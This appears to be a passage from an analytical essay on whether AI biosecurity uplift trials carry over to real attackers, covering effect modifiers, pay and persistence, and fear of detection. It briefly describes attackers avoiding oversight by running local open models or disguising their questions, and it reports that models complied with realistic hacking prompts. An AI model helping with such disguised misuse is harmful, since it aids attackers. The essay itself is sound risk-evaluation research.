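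The weaker form of exchangeability, which requires only equal average uplift, is an assumption of this kind, and a selection diagram cannot express it. The arrows AI access → success ← steadiness mean that AI access and steadiness may both affect success, but the arrows are the same whether or not AI helps steady people more. In the earlier example of steady hands, the criterion rejects transport because the path S → steadiness → success stays open, even though the trial's uplift estimate was correct for the attackers and only its success rates were wrong for them.

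Bareinboim and Pearl's simplest counterexample has the same feature. Their two models agree on all the data, but if everyone in the target population received the treatment, the outcome would occur in half of them under one model and in all of them under the other. The equations imply that each model's rate would be the same if nobody received the treatment, so the average effect of treatment is zero in both. Other pairs of models in which the effects also differ are easy to build, but a proof that success rates are not transportable does not by itself prove that uplift is not transportable.

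The difference matters when being in a trial itself changes how people perform. Supervision, pay and fixed sessions may all help volunteers, and on a selection diagram those influences appear as S → success, which rules out any adjustment. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, show that the usual transport formula can still give the right average effect. Applied to attackers, their weakest version replaces exchangeability with two assumptions about people with the same measured traits:

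- If attackers took part in the trial, they would gain as many points from AI as the volunteers do.
- Attackers gain as many points from AI outside the trial as they would inside it.

Suppose AI raises volunteers' success rate from 10% to 14%. It would raise attackers' rate from 15% to 19% in the trial's laboratory and from 5% to 9% at home. Both assumptions hold, and the formula correctly gives the uplift of 4 percentage points, but it doesn't give attackers' success rates at home, with or without AI.

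The assumption about conditions outside the trial is the less familiar of the two, and a researcher could satisfy one while violating the other. For instance, if bad equipment ruined most attempts at home, better advice from AI would make fewer of them succeed than in the trial. Ung and colleagues call it a strong assumption that no such interaction exists, but suggest that factorial trials can offer some evidence about it. Their example is HOPE-3, which randomly assigned more than 12,000 people to a statin or a placebo and, separately, to blood-pressure drugs or another placebo. The trial found no strong evidence that either treatment changed the relative effect of the other. This makes it more plausible that a statin trial's results carry over to places with worse blood-pressure care.

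Uplift researchers could copy this design by randomizing AI access and, separately, some feature of the laboratory, such as whether staff answer questions. If AI added the same number of points with and without staff help, that feature would be less of a worry. The test would cover only the features researchers varied, and it would need far more successes than the Active Site trial had.

### Graphs or potential outcomes

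Statisticians disagree about which of the two frameworks makes it easier for researchers to state such assumptions, judge them and see what follows from them. Colnet and colleagues explain that any theorem that holds for counterfactuals in one framework also holds in the other.

Pearl and Bareinboim argue that diagrams force researchers to commit to specific assumptions. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Uplift researchers declare a threat when they list differences between their participants and real attackers as a limitation. To draw a selection diagram, they would have to specify which mechanisms they think the two groups share, and critics could then attack those claims one by one. Colnet and colleagues found diagrams useful for discussing assumptions with clinicians. They also found no counterpart in the potential-outcomes literature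 to the kind of formula applied to hours above. But they report that ready-made statistical estimators for formulas derived from graphs are still scarce.

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, object that selection diagrams do not represent interventions on the selection nodes. S records which population a person belongs to, so the diagram cannot represent how an attacker would perform if he were placed in the trial. A trial's procedures can affect outcomes separately from the traits of the people who volunteer. In one experiment they cite, researchers randomly chose which patients to ask for informed consent, then gave every patient a placebo presented as a sleeping pill. The patients who had not been asked reported better sleep.

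Dahabreh and colleagues instead use single world intervention graphs, which show potential outcomes as nodes and can represent interventions on both trial participation and treatment. The graphs show that if trial procedures affect results, an adjusted estimate under the usual exchangeability conditions is for the effect of giving attackers AI together with the trial's supervised laboratory and fixed schedule, an effect few people want to know. Interpreting the estimate as attackers' uplift in their own surroundings requires the further assumption that Ung and colleagues spell out.

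Dahabreh and colleagues also observe that the same exchangeability condition can hold under many different graphs, so a researcher who relies on the condition need not decide which graph is correct. This helps if she has good grounds for the condition itself. But she has no outcomes for attackers to check it against, and her grounds will usually be beliefs about what causes success and how attackers differ, which are what a diagram records. A diagram would have shown the problem with self-taught attackers, which is easy to miss in a statement about average potential outcomes. Potential outcomes are still needed to state the claim that AI adds the same number of points at home as in a supervised laboratory, because a diagram's arrows cannot express it.

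## Skill, motivation and persistence as effect modifiers

Attackers probably differ from trial volunteers in dozens of ways, and most of those differences do not distort a transported estimate. A trait threatens the estimate only if it meets two conditions among people with the same measured traits X:

- The trait is more common, or stronger, among attackers than among volunteers, or the reverse.
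- AI adds a different number of percentage points for people who have more of the trait.

For a trait that people either have or lack, attackers' uplift at a given x exceeds volunteers' uplift by

(share of attackers with the trait − share of volunteers with it) × (uplift with the trait − uplift without it)

provided that the two groups would otherwise gain equally. In the earlier motivation example, three quarters of the attackers and a quarter of the volunteers were highly motivated, and AI added 10 points for highly motivated people and 2 for the rest. The difference is 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. If either factor were zero, there would be no error.

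If X includes laboratory experience, for instance, skill is a threat only to the extent that equally experienced people still differ in it.

Checking the first condition requires data on attackers, but researchers can test the second on their own volunteers. Skill, motivation and persistence are obvious traits to test. So far, researchers have tested some kinds of skill in small samples, and have mostly tried to imitate attackers' motivation rather than test whether it changes the uplift.

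### What the Active Site subgroup tests can rule out

Hong and colleagues looked for effect modifiers only in the cell culture task, because few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each trait, they estimated the factor by which AI's odds ratio changes when the trait rises by one standard deviation. A factor of 1 means that AI multiplies the odds of success equally at every level of the trait.

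| Trait | Change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with AI (self-reported) | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

None of these results is statistically significant. The P value of 0.90 for reasoning ability only means that the estimate is close to 1. It isn't especially good evidence that reasoning ability doesn't matter, because the confidence interval for reasoning is the widest of the three.

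That interval excludes little, even when converted to percentage points. Reasoning ability did predict success, with each additional standard deviation nearly doubling the odds. Using the whole trial's success rates as a rough guide, one end of the interval would mean that AI raises the success rate by about 20 points for people one standard deviation above average in reasoning and lowers it by about 6 points for people one standard deviation below. The other end would mean that AI lowers the rate by about 8 points for the stronger reasoners and raises it by about 36 points for the weaker ones.

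The tests are imprecise because estimating a difference between two effects takes far more data than estimating one effect. Across all participants, the AI arm's success rate in cell culture was 13.6 points higher, with a standard error of about 7.8 points. If a trait splits the volunteers into equal halves, the standard error of the uplift in each half is √2 times larger, or about 11 points. The standard error of the difference between the two uplifts is √2 times larger again, or about 15.5 points. Estimating this difference as precisely as the average uplift therefore takes four times as many people.

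Suppose AI really added 20.4 points in one half and 6.8 in the other, a difference as large as the average effect. A trial of 153 people would have only about a 14% chance of detecting this difference, and an 80% chance would require nearly 1,600 people. With 153 people, the uplifts would have to differ by about 44 points for an 80% chance of detection, for instance if AI added 35 points in one half and took away 8 in the other.

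Hong and colleagues used the full range of scores instead of splitting people into halves, which loses less information. Still, judging by their confidence intervals, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of biology experience only if each standard deviation of experience changed AI's odds ratio by a factor of at least about 2.7. For reasoning, the factor would have had to be at least about 3.5.

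The volunteers also covered a narrow range of experience. They averaged under 5 on the 30-point scale of biology experience, with a standard deviation of about 5, so an attacker who scored 19 would be three standard deviations above the average. If the trend continued that far, AI's odds ratio of about 1.8 would fall to 0.56 for this attacker. Extrapolating from the ends of the confidence interval gives odds ratios from 0.07 to 4.5. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on whether AI would help or hinder such a person.

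The timing of these measurements is a smaller problem. Only 127 volunteers took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study instead of before randomization. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably don't change a reasoning score much, but they could affect who stays long enough to be tested. Volunteers completed the "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, after the two arms had worked under different conditions.

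In those surveys, volunteers also rated their perfectionism and their self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they can cope with difficult tasks. These ratings are the closest the trial came to measuring motivation or persistence as a trait. The two arms had similar averages on both, as random assignment should produce. That similarity cannot be used to judge whether AI helps perfectionists more than other people, and Hong and colleagues report no test of that.

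### Skill could raise or lower uplift

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who know a field can judge an AI system's suggestions and ask it precise questions, whereas novices may not notice a wrong answer. If so, uplift should rise with skill, and a trial of novices would understate the uplift for trained attackers.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, instead expect uplift to be greatest among people with some training. They argue that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, and that people with more training could already plan an attack without it. In their study of a pre-release model, researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights had 527 people without expertise write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with or without the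 model, and had experts grade the plans. For most of the weapon types, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field.

They also argue that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect. This seems wrong if the groups being compared are similar, because skilled people would raise the scores of both. If AI helps skilled people little, including them would lower the average uplift. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is only about novices, but then the study cannot test the claim that experts gain little.

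Both accounts could be right if uplift rises with skill up to a point and then falls. The Active Site estimate suggests less uplift among people with more biology experience, but the interval is also consistent with more uplift, and most of the volunteers scored in the bottom third of the scale.

Skill at using AI is a separate trait, and attackers could have more or less of it than students do. Several practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that participants with AI access do much better if they are good at using it. Some people do not know, for example, that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Yet the estimate for prior AI experience suggests less uplift among experienced users. This may be due to chance, the four-hour course may have brought beginners up to the level of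 experienced users, or self-reports may be a poor measure of skill.

Gupta and colleagues tried to balance AI experience across their groups. Balancing a trait keeps it from distorting the comparison between groups, but does not show whether the trait changes AI's effect. Testing that requires comparing uplift between people with different levels of the trait.

### Money and role-play as stand-ins for commitment

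Researchers can't recruit people who are committed to an attack, but they can try to make volunteers work as if they were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* observes that many threat scenarios involve "highly motivated, persistent individuals" and advises researchers to use pay to motivate volunteers similarly. It suggests an hourly rate suited to the volunteers' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a ten-person pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, raises the same idea more cautiously. Pay might attract people who care mainly about the money and therefore approach the work differently. It also must not be so high that it becomes coercive. The paper assumes that college students will already be highly motivated.

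All participants in the Active Site trial were offered hourly pay and a completion bonus on the same terms, and those who withdrew kept their pay for the time they had spent. Because these terms did not vary, the trial offers no evidence about whether better pay would have changed AI's effect.

Gupta and colleagues had participants role-play attackers. Participants received a roughly one-page profile, based on real cases, that described an imagined attacker's life, radicalization and goals, and then wrote their plans in the first person. Facilitators checked in during the sessions, which lasted six hours on the first day and four on the second, and the organizers built in activities to keep participants engaged. Participants with and without the model all worked from a persona, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the persona changed the model's effect.

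Neither method is likely to produce real ideological commitment. Transport requires volunteers to gain as much from AI as attackers with the same measured traits would, but they need not feel what attackers feel. Money may be enough to motivate some of the behaviour involved. A student who stands to lose a large bonus has a reason to read instructions carefully, check a doubtful answer and repeat a failed step.

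Money is probably a worse substitute for commitment to a cause when the work goes badly for a long time. A student paid by the hour can quit after six weeks of failure and look for another job, but someone who has organized his life around a cause may continue long after any ethically acceptable bonus would have stopped keeping the student there.

However, committed people are not always careful. An extremist might be impatient, or so sure of himself that he never checks what a chatbot tells him. Paying volunteers to be diligent could then make them less like him. Even if researchers knew that attackers were more committed than students, they could not conclude that attackers would use AI better.

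Role-playing an attacker can affect which options participants choose when writing a plan, since they may ask themselves what the attacker would do. They may also act out their own stereotypes of extremists. Role-play seems less likely to make them keep searching for an answer after the search has become tedious. It may therefore be of some use in a study of written plans, but it seems unlikely to keep participants doing laboratory work for eight weeks.

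### Better performance does not mean greater uplift

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives "may have a dramatic effect on participant performance". That is plausible, but a bonus could greatly improve performance without changing uplift. Suppose a bonus doubles the success rate of participants without AI from 10% to 20%. The table shows three possible results.

| Effect of the bonus on uplift | No bonus: without AI → with AI | Bonus: without AI → with AI | Uplift without bonus | Uplift with bonus |
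|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% → 14% | 20% → 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Increases it | 10% → 14% | 20% → 32% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Reduces it | 10% → 14% | 20% → 21% | 4 points | 1 point |

The bonus improves performance in every row, with and without AI. Motivation might increase uplift if it leads people to ask the AI system more follow-up questions and catch more of its mistakes. It might decrease uplift if motivated people find the same information in textbooks when they have no AI. In the first row, a trial with unmotivated volunteers would correctly estimate the uplift in percentage points for motivated attackers.

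To learn whether motivation is an effect modifier, researchers need success rates with and without AI, both for people who are paid a bonus and for people who are not. A trial in which everyone or no one is paid a bonus gives only two of these four rates. Evidence that bonuses improve performance among people without AI also gives only two.

There is still a good case for following the advice in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. If attackers behave like volunteers who have been offered a bonus, a trial that pays bonuses gives the right uplift in all three rows, so researchers would not need to know which row is true. The advice is less useful if a bonus does not make volunteers behave like attackers.

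Bonuses can also distort a trial by encouraging people to cheat, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes. The main worry is the internet-only control arm, whose members can easily open a chatbot at home. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20%, and a bonus tempts one in five people in the control arm to use it secretly. The control arm's success rate rises to 12%, and the measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 8. A researcher comparing trials with and without bonuses might conclude that motivation reduces uplift, when the bonus had only increased cheating.

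AI use in the internet arm was probably a small problem in the Active Site trial, where volunteers worked on monitored computers. Four of the 76 people in that arm admitted using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

### The attendance analysis

Persistence here means a tendency to keep trying after failure that a person has before anyone gives or denies them AI. Hours worked differ from persistence because they also depend on the person's other commitments and, as in the selection diagram, on whether the person has AI.

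The Active Site trial left little room for persistence to affect the results. Volunteers could keep attending and retry a task as often as they liked, but the rules forbade them to study or practise outside the sessions, so nobody could work for more than 156 hours.

Hong and colleagues ran a separate analysis of people who met an attendance rule. Volunteers met it if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. A session counted only if the volunteer was present for at least 90% of it. In each arm, 64 people met the rule. The bottom row of the table follows by subtraction.

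| Cell culture | AI arm | Internet arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points |
| Met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points |
| Did not meet it | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | −1.3 points |

The difference among those who met the rule is statistically significant (P = 0.025 in a one-sided test), but the difference among all participants narrowly misses significance (P = 0.059). These results do not by themselves establish that AI helps persistent people more, or that it would therefore help determined attackers more than the trial's average.

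Part of the contrast arises because people who leave a trial early mostly fail with or without AI, so their uplift is close to zero. If AI adds 17.2 points for the five sixths who stay and nothing for the rest, the average is about 14 points, which is close to what Hong and colleagues found. The figures do not show that the most persistent people gain more than others who also stay. Attendance is also a crude measure of persistence, since people miss sessions because of illness or exams.

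The comparison between attenders may also be biased, because having AI could affect who kept coming after randomization, leaving the attenders in the two arms no longer comparable. AI might encourage someone who would otherwise have given up, and drive away someone else who was tired of its bad advice.

We can sort volunteers by whether they would attend with AI and without it, as we did with people who might attempt an attack. Both arms include people who would attend either way, but the AI arm also includes people who attend only if they have AI, and the internet arm includes people who attend only if they don't. An effect among persistent people would have to be the effect on those who attend either way, but nobody can tell which volunteers they are. Even if equal numbers attend in each arm, the two groups may still be different, since AI could keep some people in the trial and drive out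 just as many others.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that ten of the 64 attenders in each arm would have dropped out if assigned to the other arm. This is close to the largest number the attendance figures allow.

- If those ten all succeeded in the AI arm and all failed in the internet arm, then the people who attend either way succeeded in 41 of 54 cases with AI and 40 of 54 without it. Their uplift would be only about 2 points.
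- If those ten all failed in the AI arm and all succeeded in the internet arm, the figures would be 51 of 54 and 30 of 54, an uplift of about 39 points.

If each arm had three such people instead of ten, the uplift would be between 13 and 23 points. The uplift therefore stays positive with a little selection of this kind but may not with a lot, and we do not know how much there was.

The attendance rule also made no real difference to the trial's main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. All nine people who completed them met the rule, four of 64 in the AI arm and five of 64 in the internet arm, so there is no sign of uplift on this outcome among attenders.

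### Persistence may add to AI's help or replace it

A persistent person might get more out of an AI system. Chatbots often give wrong answers, and someone who rephrases the question, compares models and reports back on what failed may eventually get a right one. If so, uplift would be greater among determined attackers than among ordinary volunteers.

The Active Site data offer little support for this view, although they don't refute it. Within the AI arm, people who used the models more heavily did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of persistent use.

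A persistent person might achieve without AI what others achieve only with it. In the cell culture task, half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet arm by day 45. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. If AI mainly saves time and prevents failed attempts, it makes less difference to someone willing to spend another month on the task.

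The Los Alamos pilot had a similar result. Volunteers attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and those who failed could try again. After one attempt, one of the five people with only the internet had finished all three days, compared with three of the five who also had ChatGPT. After a second attempt, the numbers were three and four, so the gap fell from 40 percentage points to 20. But with five people in each group, this could easily be chance, and staff gave people who were stuck some guidance before they tried again.

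A simple model shows how both views can be right. The pilot's write-up imagines a highly dedicated attacker who has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure. Let q be this chance of giving up, and let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A person either succeeds at the first attempt, or fails, carries on and is back where he started. His chance P of eventually succeeding therefore satisfies

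P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P, so P = p / (p + q − pq)

Suppose AI raises the success rate per attempt from 2% to 4%.

| Chance of giving up after each failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 3.8 points | 1.96 |
| 10% | 16.9% | 29.4% | 12.5 points | 1.74 |
| 3% | 40.5% | 58.1% | 17.7 points | 1.44 |
| 1% | 67.1% | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 1.20 |
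| 0.1% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 2.3 points | 1.02 |

Uplift in percentage points first rises with persistence and then falls. People who give up easily make too few attempts for AI to help much, while people who almost never give up usually succeed without it. If volunteers have a 50% chance of giving up after each failure and attackers have a 1% chance, the trial understates the attackers' uplift by a factor of more than three. If the figures are 3% for volunteers and 0.1% for attackers, the trial greatly overstates it. We therefore can't infer whether a trial overstates or understates attackers' uplift just from knowing that they are more persistent than volunteers.

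The model assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that time and materials never run out, and that AI does not affect when people give up. Its last rows also assume that everyone could eventually succeed without AI. Someone who can't find a workable method on his own might repeat the same mistake forever. If p is zero without AI and 4% with it, uplift keeps rising with persistence, reaching about 81 points for a person with a 1% chance of giving up after each failed attempt. Persistence can therefore replace AI if AI only speeds up a task the person could eventually do alone, but not if the person needs AI to do it at all.

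### A trial that randomizes pay and time

Researchers could settle some of this by randomizing the conditions meant to stand in for commitment. The study by Gupta and colleagues shows why the time allowed needs its own comparison. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. The researchers attributed the improvement to the model, but these participants had also had four more hours to work. A second group wrote plans without the model on the first day and did not return. If it had revised its plans on the second day, still without the model, the researchers could have separated the model's effect from that of extra time.

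The experts who graded the plans were told that a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare, and that they should not mark down a plan for being brief. These instructions make up for details that participants had no time to write down, but they don't show how much more the model would have helped participants over several weeks.

A laboratory trial could make three separate random assignments:

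- AI and the internet, or the internet alone
- hourly pay alone, or hourly pay plus large bonuses for reaching milestones
- a deadline of eight weeks or of sixteen

All volunteers should respond to the same advertisement, and researchers should randomly assign the pay schemes only after people have enrolled. The bonus then cannot affect who applies, which partly addresses the concern about attracting people who care mainly about money. Researchers would also measure persistence before any random assignment, for instance by timing how long people keep working on an unsolvable puzzle. They would need to monitor the computers, especially in the group with a bonus but no AI.

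To see whether pay changes uplift, researchers would calculate

(success with AI and bonus − success with bonus alone) − (success with AI alone − success with neither)

In the middle row of the earlier table, this is 12 − 4 = 8 points. The calculation for the deadline works the same way. Neither calculation requires selecting people by attendance, because the lottery sets both the pay and the deadline. Randomizing the deadline is also better than checking everyone's progress after eight and sixteen weeks, since people may pace themselves to the time they have.

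Such a trial would be expensive because it would need about 2,900 people, 19 times as many as Active Site enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference of 8 points. A shorter task would reduce the cost per participant. Researchers could also record how many steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, instead of only whether he finishes. This would probably take fewer people because it uses more of the information from each one. Testing role-play would be cheaper still, since researchers who already use personas could give half of the participants a neutral brief instead.

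Randomizing pay shows how uplift changes when the same kind of people have a stronger reason to succeed. People who have always been persistent may also have other habits, such as keeping good notes, so researchers should also compare uplift between volunteers with high and low persistence scores. Because this second comparison is not randomized, persistent volunteers might gain more because they keep good notes, and the result would then carry over only to persistent attackers who do the same.

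Researchers could more reasonably leave motivation and persistence out of X if precise estimates showed that uplift barely changed across pay schemes, deadlines and persistence scores. If uplift changed a lot, they would have to estimate how motivated and persistent attackers are. An ethical bonus or an affordable deadline may not reproduce the motivation and persistence of the most committed attackers, and the table of giving-up rates shows how risky it would be to extrapolate that far.

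## Risk tolerance, secrecy and other conditions of real attacks

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports from 16 interviews that students and other stand-ins differ systematically from real adversaries in their "motivations, incentives, and constraints". Researchers can study motivation and persistence because volunteers differ in them. They cannot study the fear of arrest in the same way, because a trial usually puts everyone under the same constraints, and no volunteer risks prison by asking a chatbot for help.

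### Traits and conditions

If volunteers vary in a trait that nobody measured, researchers can measure it with a questionnaire in the next trial. They would still need to know how common the trait is among attackers, but the trial would include people who have it. A questionnaire doesn't help with a condition that is the same for every volunteer but different for attackers, because every volunteer would give the same answer.

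Let Y¹(c) and Y⁰(c) be the results a person would get with and without AI under conditions c.

- The trial estimates E[Y¹(trial) − Y⁰(trial) | D = 1].
- The claim about attackers concerns E[Y¹(attack) − Y⁰(attack) | D = 0].

Reweighting a trial's results changes the mix of people they represent, but not the conditions those people worked under. It can't represent attackers with makeshift equipment, because no volunteers in the trial had such equipment. A researcher has to run another trial that varies the equipment, or assume that equipment does not change uplift, even if it changes success rates.

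A condition that never varies can also hide how much a trait matters. Suppose, for example, that fear of arrest keeps cautious people from using AI much.

| | Uplift with no danger of arrest | Uplift with danger of arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-tolerant people | 6 points | 6 points |
| Cautious people | 6 points | 1 point |

A trial measures uplift under the conditions in the first column. Even with a perfect measure of risk tolerance and thousands of volunteers, researchers would find the same uplift in both rows and conclude that risk tolerance can be left out of X. If half of the attackers are cautious, their true average uplift is 3.5 points, not 6.

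Paskov and colleagues grade nine problems with uplift studies by how much worse language models make them than in other trials. They give recruiting the right people the mildest grade, which they define as meaning that standard remedies are still "largely adequate". That may be right for a study that wanted lawyers and had to settle for law students. It seems too mild for studies of attackers, since researchers could not enrol someone who is actually hiding from the police, however much they paid or advertised. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees concerned worst-case misuse.

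### Fear of detection

Some attackers with access to AI may avoid using it because they expect the company to read their messages and report them. Trial volunteers don't have this worry. If AI would add 6 points for any attacker who used it, but a third of attackers avoid it, the average uplift from access is only 4 points.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that judging the risk from a model's hacking abilities requires knowing whether attackers will adopt it. They expect adoption to depend on cost, ease of use, and whether AI helps attackers reach more victims and get past defences. By these criteria, criminals should have been quick to use language models for phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT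 came out. Writing the emails may never have been the hard part. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails because only the most gullible people reply to them, in which case a trial that scored emails on fluency would measure the wrong thing. The 2023 figures are old, though, and they are weak evidence about fear of detection, which is one of several possible reasons for slow adoption.

Frightened attackers may also change how they use AI instead of giving it up. They could download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company can see their messages. Zhang cites an estimate that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones, so switching might set an attacker back by up to a year of AI progress. The gap might be much smaller in some areas. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading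 closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge.

An attacker could also keep using a commercial chatbot but disguise the purpose of the questions. Vague questions tend to get worse answers, but Rodriguez and colleagues, in their reanalysis of the Active Site trial, found that 2026 models handle low-quality prompts much better than mid-2025 models did. If disguised questions resemble the clumsy questions of novices, disguising them now lowers the quality of the answers less than it did in mid-2025.

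Fear can also raise uplift, because an attacker who works without AI may need help from people, who can report him. A bold attacker asks for help anyway and already does fairly well without AI, while a fearful one asks nobody, so a private model might be the first source of advice he dares to use. If AI raises the bold attacker's chance of success from 15% to 18% and the fearful one's from 8% to 14%, the fearful attacker gains twice as much. The Active Site trial could not have detected this pattern, because it barred both arms from asking anyone for help.

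Researchers could test the effect of fear without putting anyone in danger. They could tell a random half of the AI arm that a reviewer will read their chats and cut their bonus for every message that reveals what they are trying to make. A random half of the internet arm would face the same rule for their searches. Losing part of a bonus is far less serious than going to prison, so the size of the effect would not carry over to real attackers. But the trial would show whether participants with something to hide give up on AI or learn to use it without revealing their goal.

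### Willingness to accept danger

Risk tolerance also affects what people do with the advice they get. Suppose that everyone has a 10% chance of success without AI, and that AI gives good advice to 70% of people and bad advice to the rest. Following good advice raises the chance of success to 25%, following bad advice reduces it to zero, and rejecting the advice leaves it at 10%.

| How people treat AI's advice | Success with AI | Uplift |
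|---|---|---|
| They check it, follow all the good advice and reject all the bad | 20.5% | 10.5 points |
| They follow everything | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| They reject all the bad advice, but also half of the good advice because it seems dangerous | 15.3% | 5.3 points |

Reckless people gain less from AI than careful people who are not easily frightened, but more than people who are put off by danger. A researcher who knew only that attackers take more risks than students therefore could not tell whether attackers' uplift is higher or lower than students'.

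The Active Site volunteers had little reason to behave like the people in the last row. Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials for all the tasks, gave everyone safety training and excluded anyone who refused to follow the laboratory's rules, so a timid volunteer could follow the AI's advice as readily as a bold one. In a real attack, a timid person might refuse similar advice, and a reckless one might injure himself before finishing. If such accidents are equally common with and without AI, they lower both the success rate and the uplift. AI could make them rarer by explaining precautions, or more common by encouraging people to try work beyond their ability.

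### What Active Site supplied and removed

Other conditions of the trial concerned equipment and rules. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the design deliberately made things very hard for novices. The missing instructions and the ban on outside help did make the work harder, but the volunteers were also given a working laboratory that somebody else had built and paid for. The table gives reasons why each condition could make attackers' uplift differ from volunteers'.

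| Same for every volunteer | Attackers might gain more from AI because | Attackers might gain less from AI because |
|---|---|---|
| Fully equipped laboratory | AI could help them make do with worse equipment | bad equipment could ruin attempts whatever AI advises |
| Materials already on the premises | AI could also help with planning and logistics | those who never get the materials cannot use laboratory advice |
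| Safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests or answers) switched off | no obvious reason | commercial models may refuse to answer |
| No questions to other people | a knowledgeable friend could catch AI's mistakes | the friend could provide the same help as AI |
| Everyone works alone | one skilled AI user could serve a whole group | group members can already fill each other's gaps |
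| No study between sessions | they could consult AI at any hour | they could also read textbooks at any hour |
| For one task, test results from an outside company within a day | they might rely on AI to judge their work | they would have less to report back to AI when something fails |

Of these conditions, only safety classifiers have an effect whose direction is clear, and they affect only attackers who use commercial models. They may also fail to detect a dangerous question. Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave leading models 100 realistic prompts, worded as ordinary technical questions a hacker might ask an assistant. The models usually complied, though their answers were only moderately accurate. Safeguards have changed since then, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had noticed a model refusing more often after an update.

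The effect of worse equipment is harder to predict. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that basic manual laboratory techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to adapt a procedure to the equipment, scale or local conditions takes months to years. The Active Site volunteers had less need to adapt procedures than someone with a makeshift laboratory would. If AI is good at such adaptation, the trial did not measure one of the main ways AI could help an attacker. If adaptation depends on seeing and handling the equipment, AI would be least useful for the task on which the attacker needs the most help.

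These conditions could also interact. An attacker with poor equipment and no test results might not know whether his equipment or the AI's advice was at fault, whereas either problem alone would be easy to find. Testing seven conditions one at a time would miss such interactions. Testing every combination, with and without AI, would take 256 groups of volunteers, so researchers would have to pick the two or three conditions they think matter most.

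### Working without a teacher

People who study bioweapons disagree about how much a novice can learn alone. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 tries to master the pipette, the basic tool for moving small amounts of liquid. On this view, AI adds little because finding instructions is not the main obstacle.

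Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement takes years to develop and usually requires a mentor. They think basic skills are much easier to acquire, and point out that high-school students and amateurs regularly acquire them. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only these skills.

The Active Site results fit parts of both accounts. More than half of the volunteers without AI succeeded at cell culture in eight weeks with no teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody learns such work without an apprenticeship. But only 6.6% of that group completed all three core tasks.

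Neither account establishes whether having a teacher would increase or reduce uplift. If a teacher and a chatbot correct the same mistakes, someone who has a teacher gains little from the chatbot. If the teacher mainly helps by pointing out which of the chatbot's answers are nonsense, someone with a teacher may gain more from AI than someone working alone. A trial could test this by giving half the participants in each arm an hour a week with an experienced technician. Since Active Site allowed no human help, its result is most relevant to attackers who have nobody to ask.

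### Money, time and organization

Attackers with enough money can buy some of the conditions that the volunteers got for free. Four of the six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors (infrastructure, money, time and organization) mostly describe an attacker's circumstances, and the other two describe knowledge and abilities. Stating the volunteers' circumstances in a trial shows which attackers the trial resembles.

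Some existing descriptions of attackers are precise enough to compare. The AI company Magic's safety policy describes a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million worth of computing power. One of RAND's categories of hacker is a single person, proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The student's computing power is worth a hundred times the hacker's maximum budget. As Zhang notes, other policies mention only "well-resourced" actors, without defining the term.

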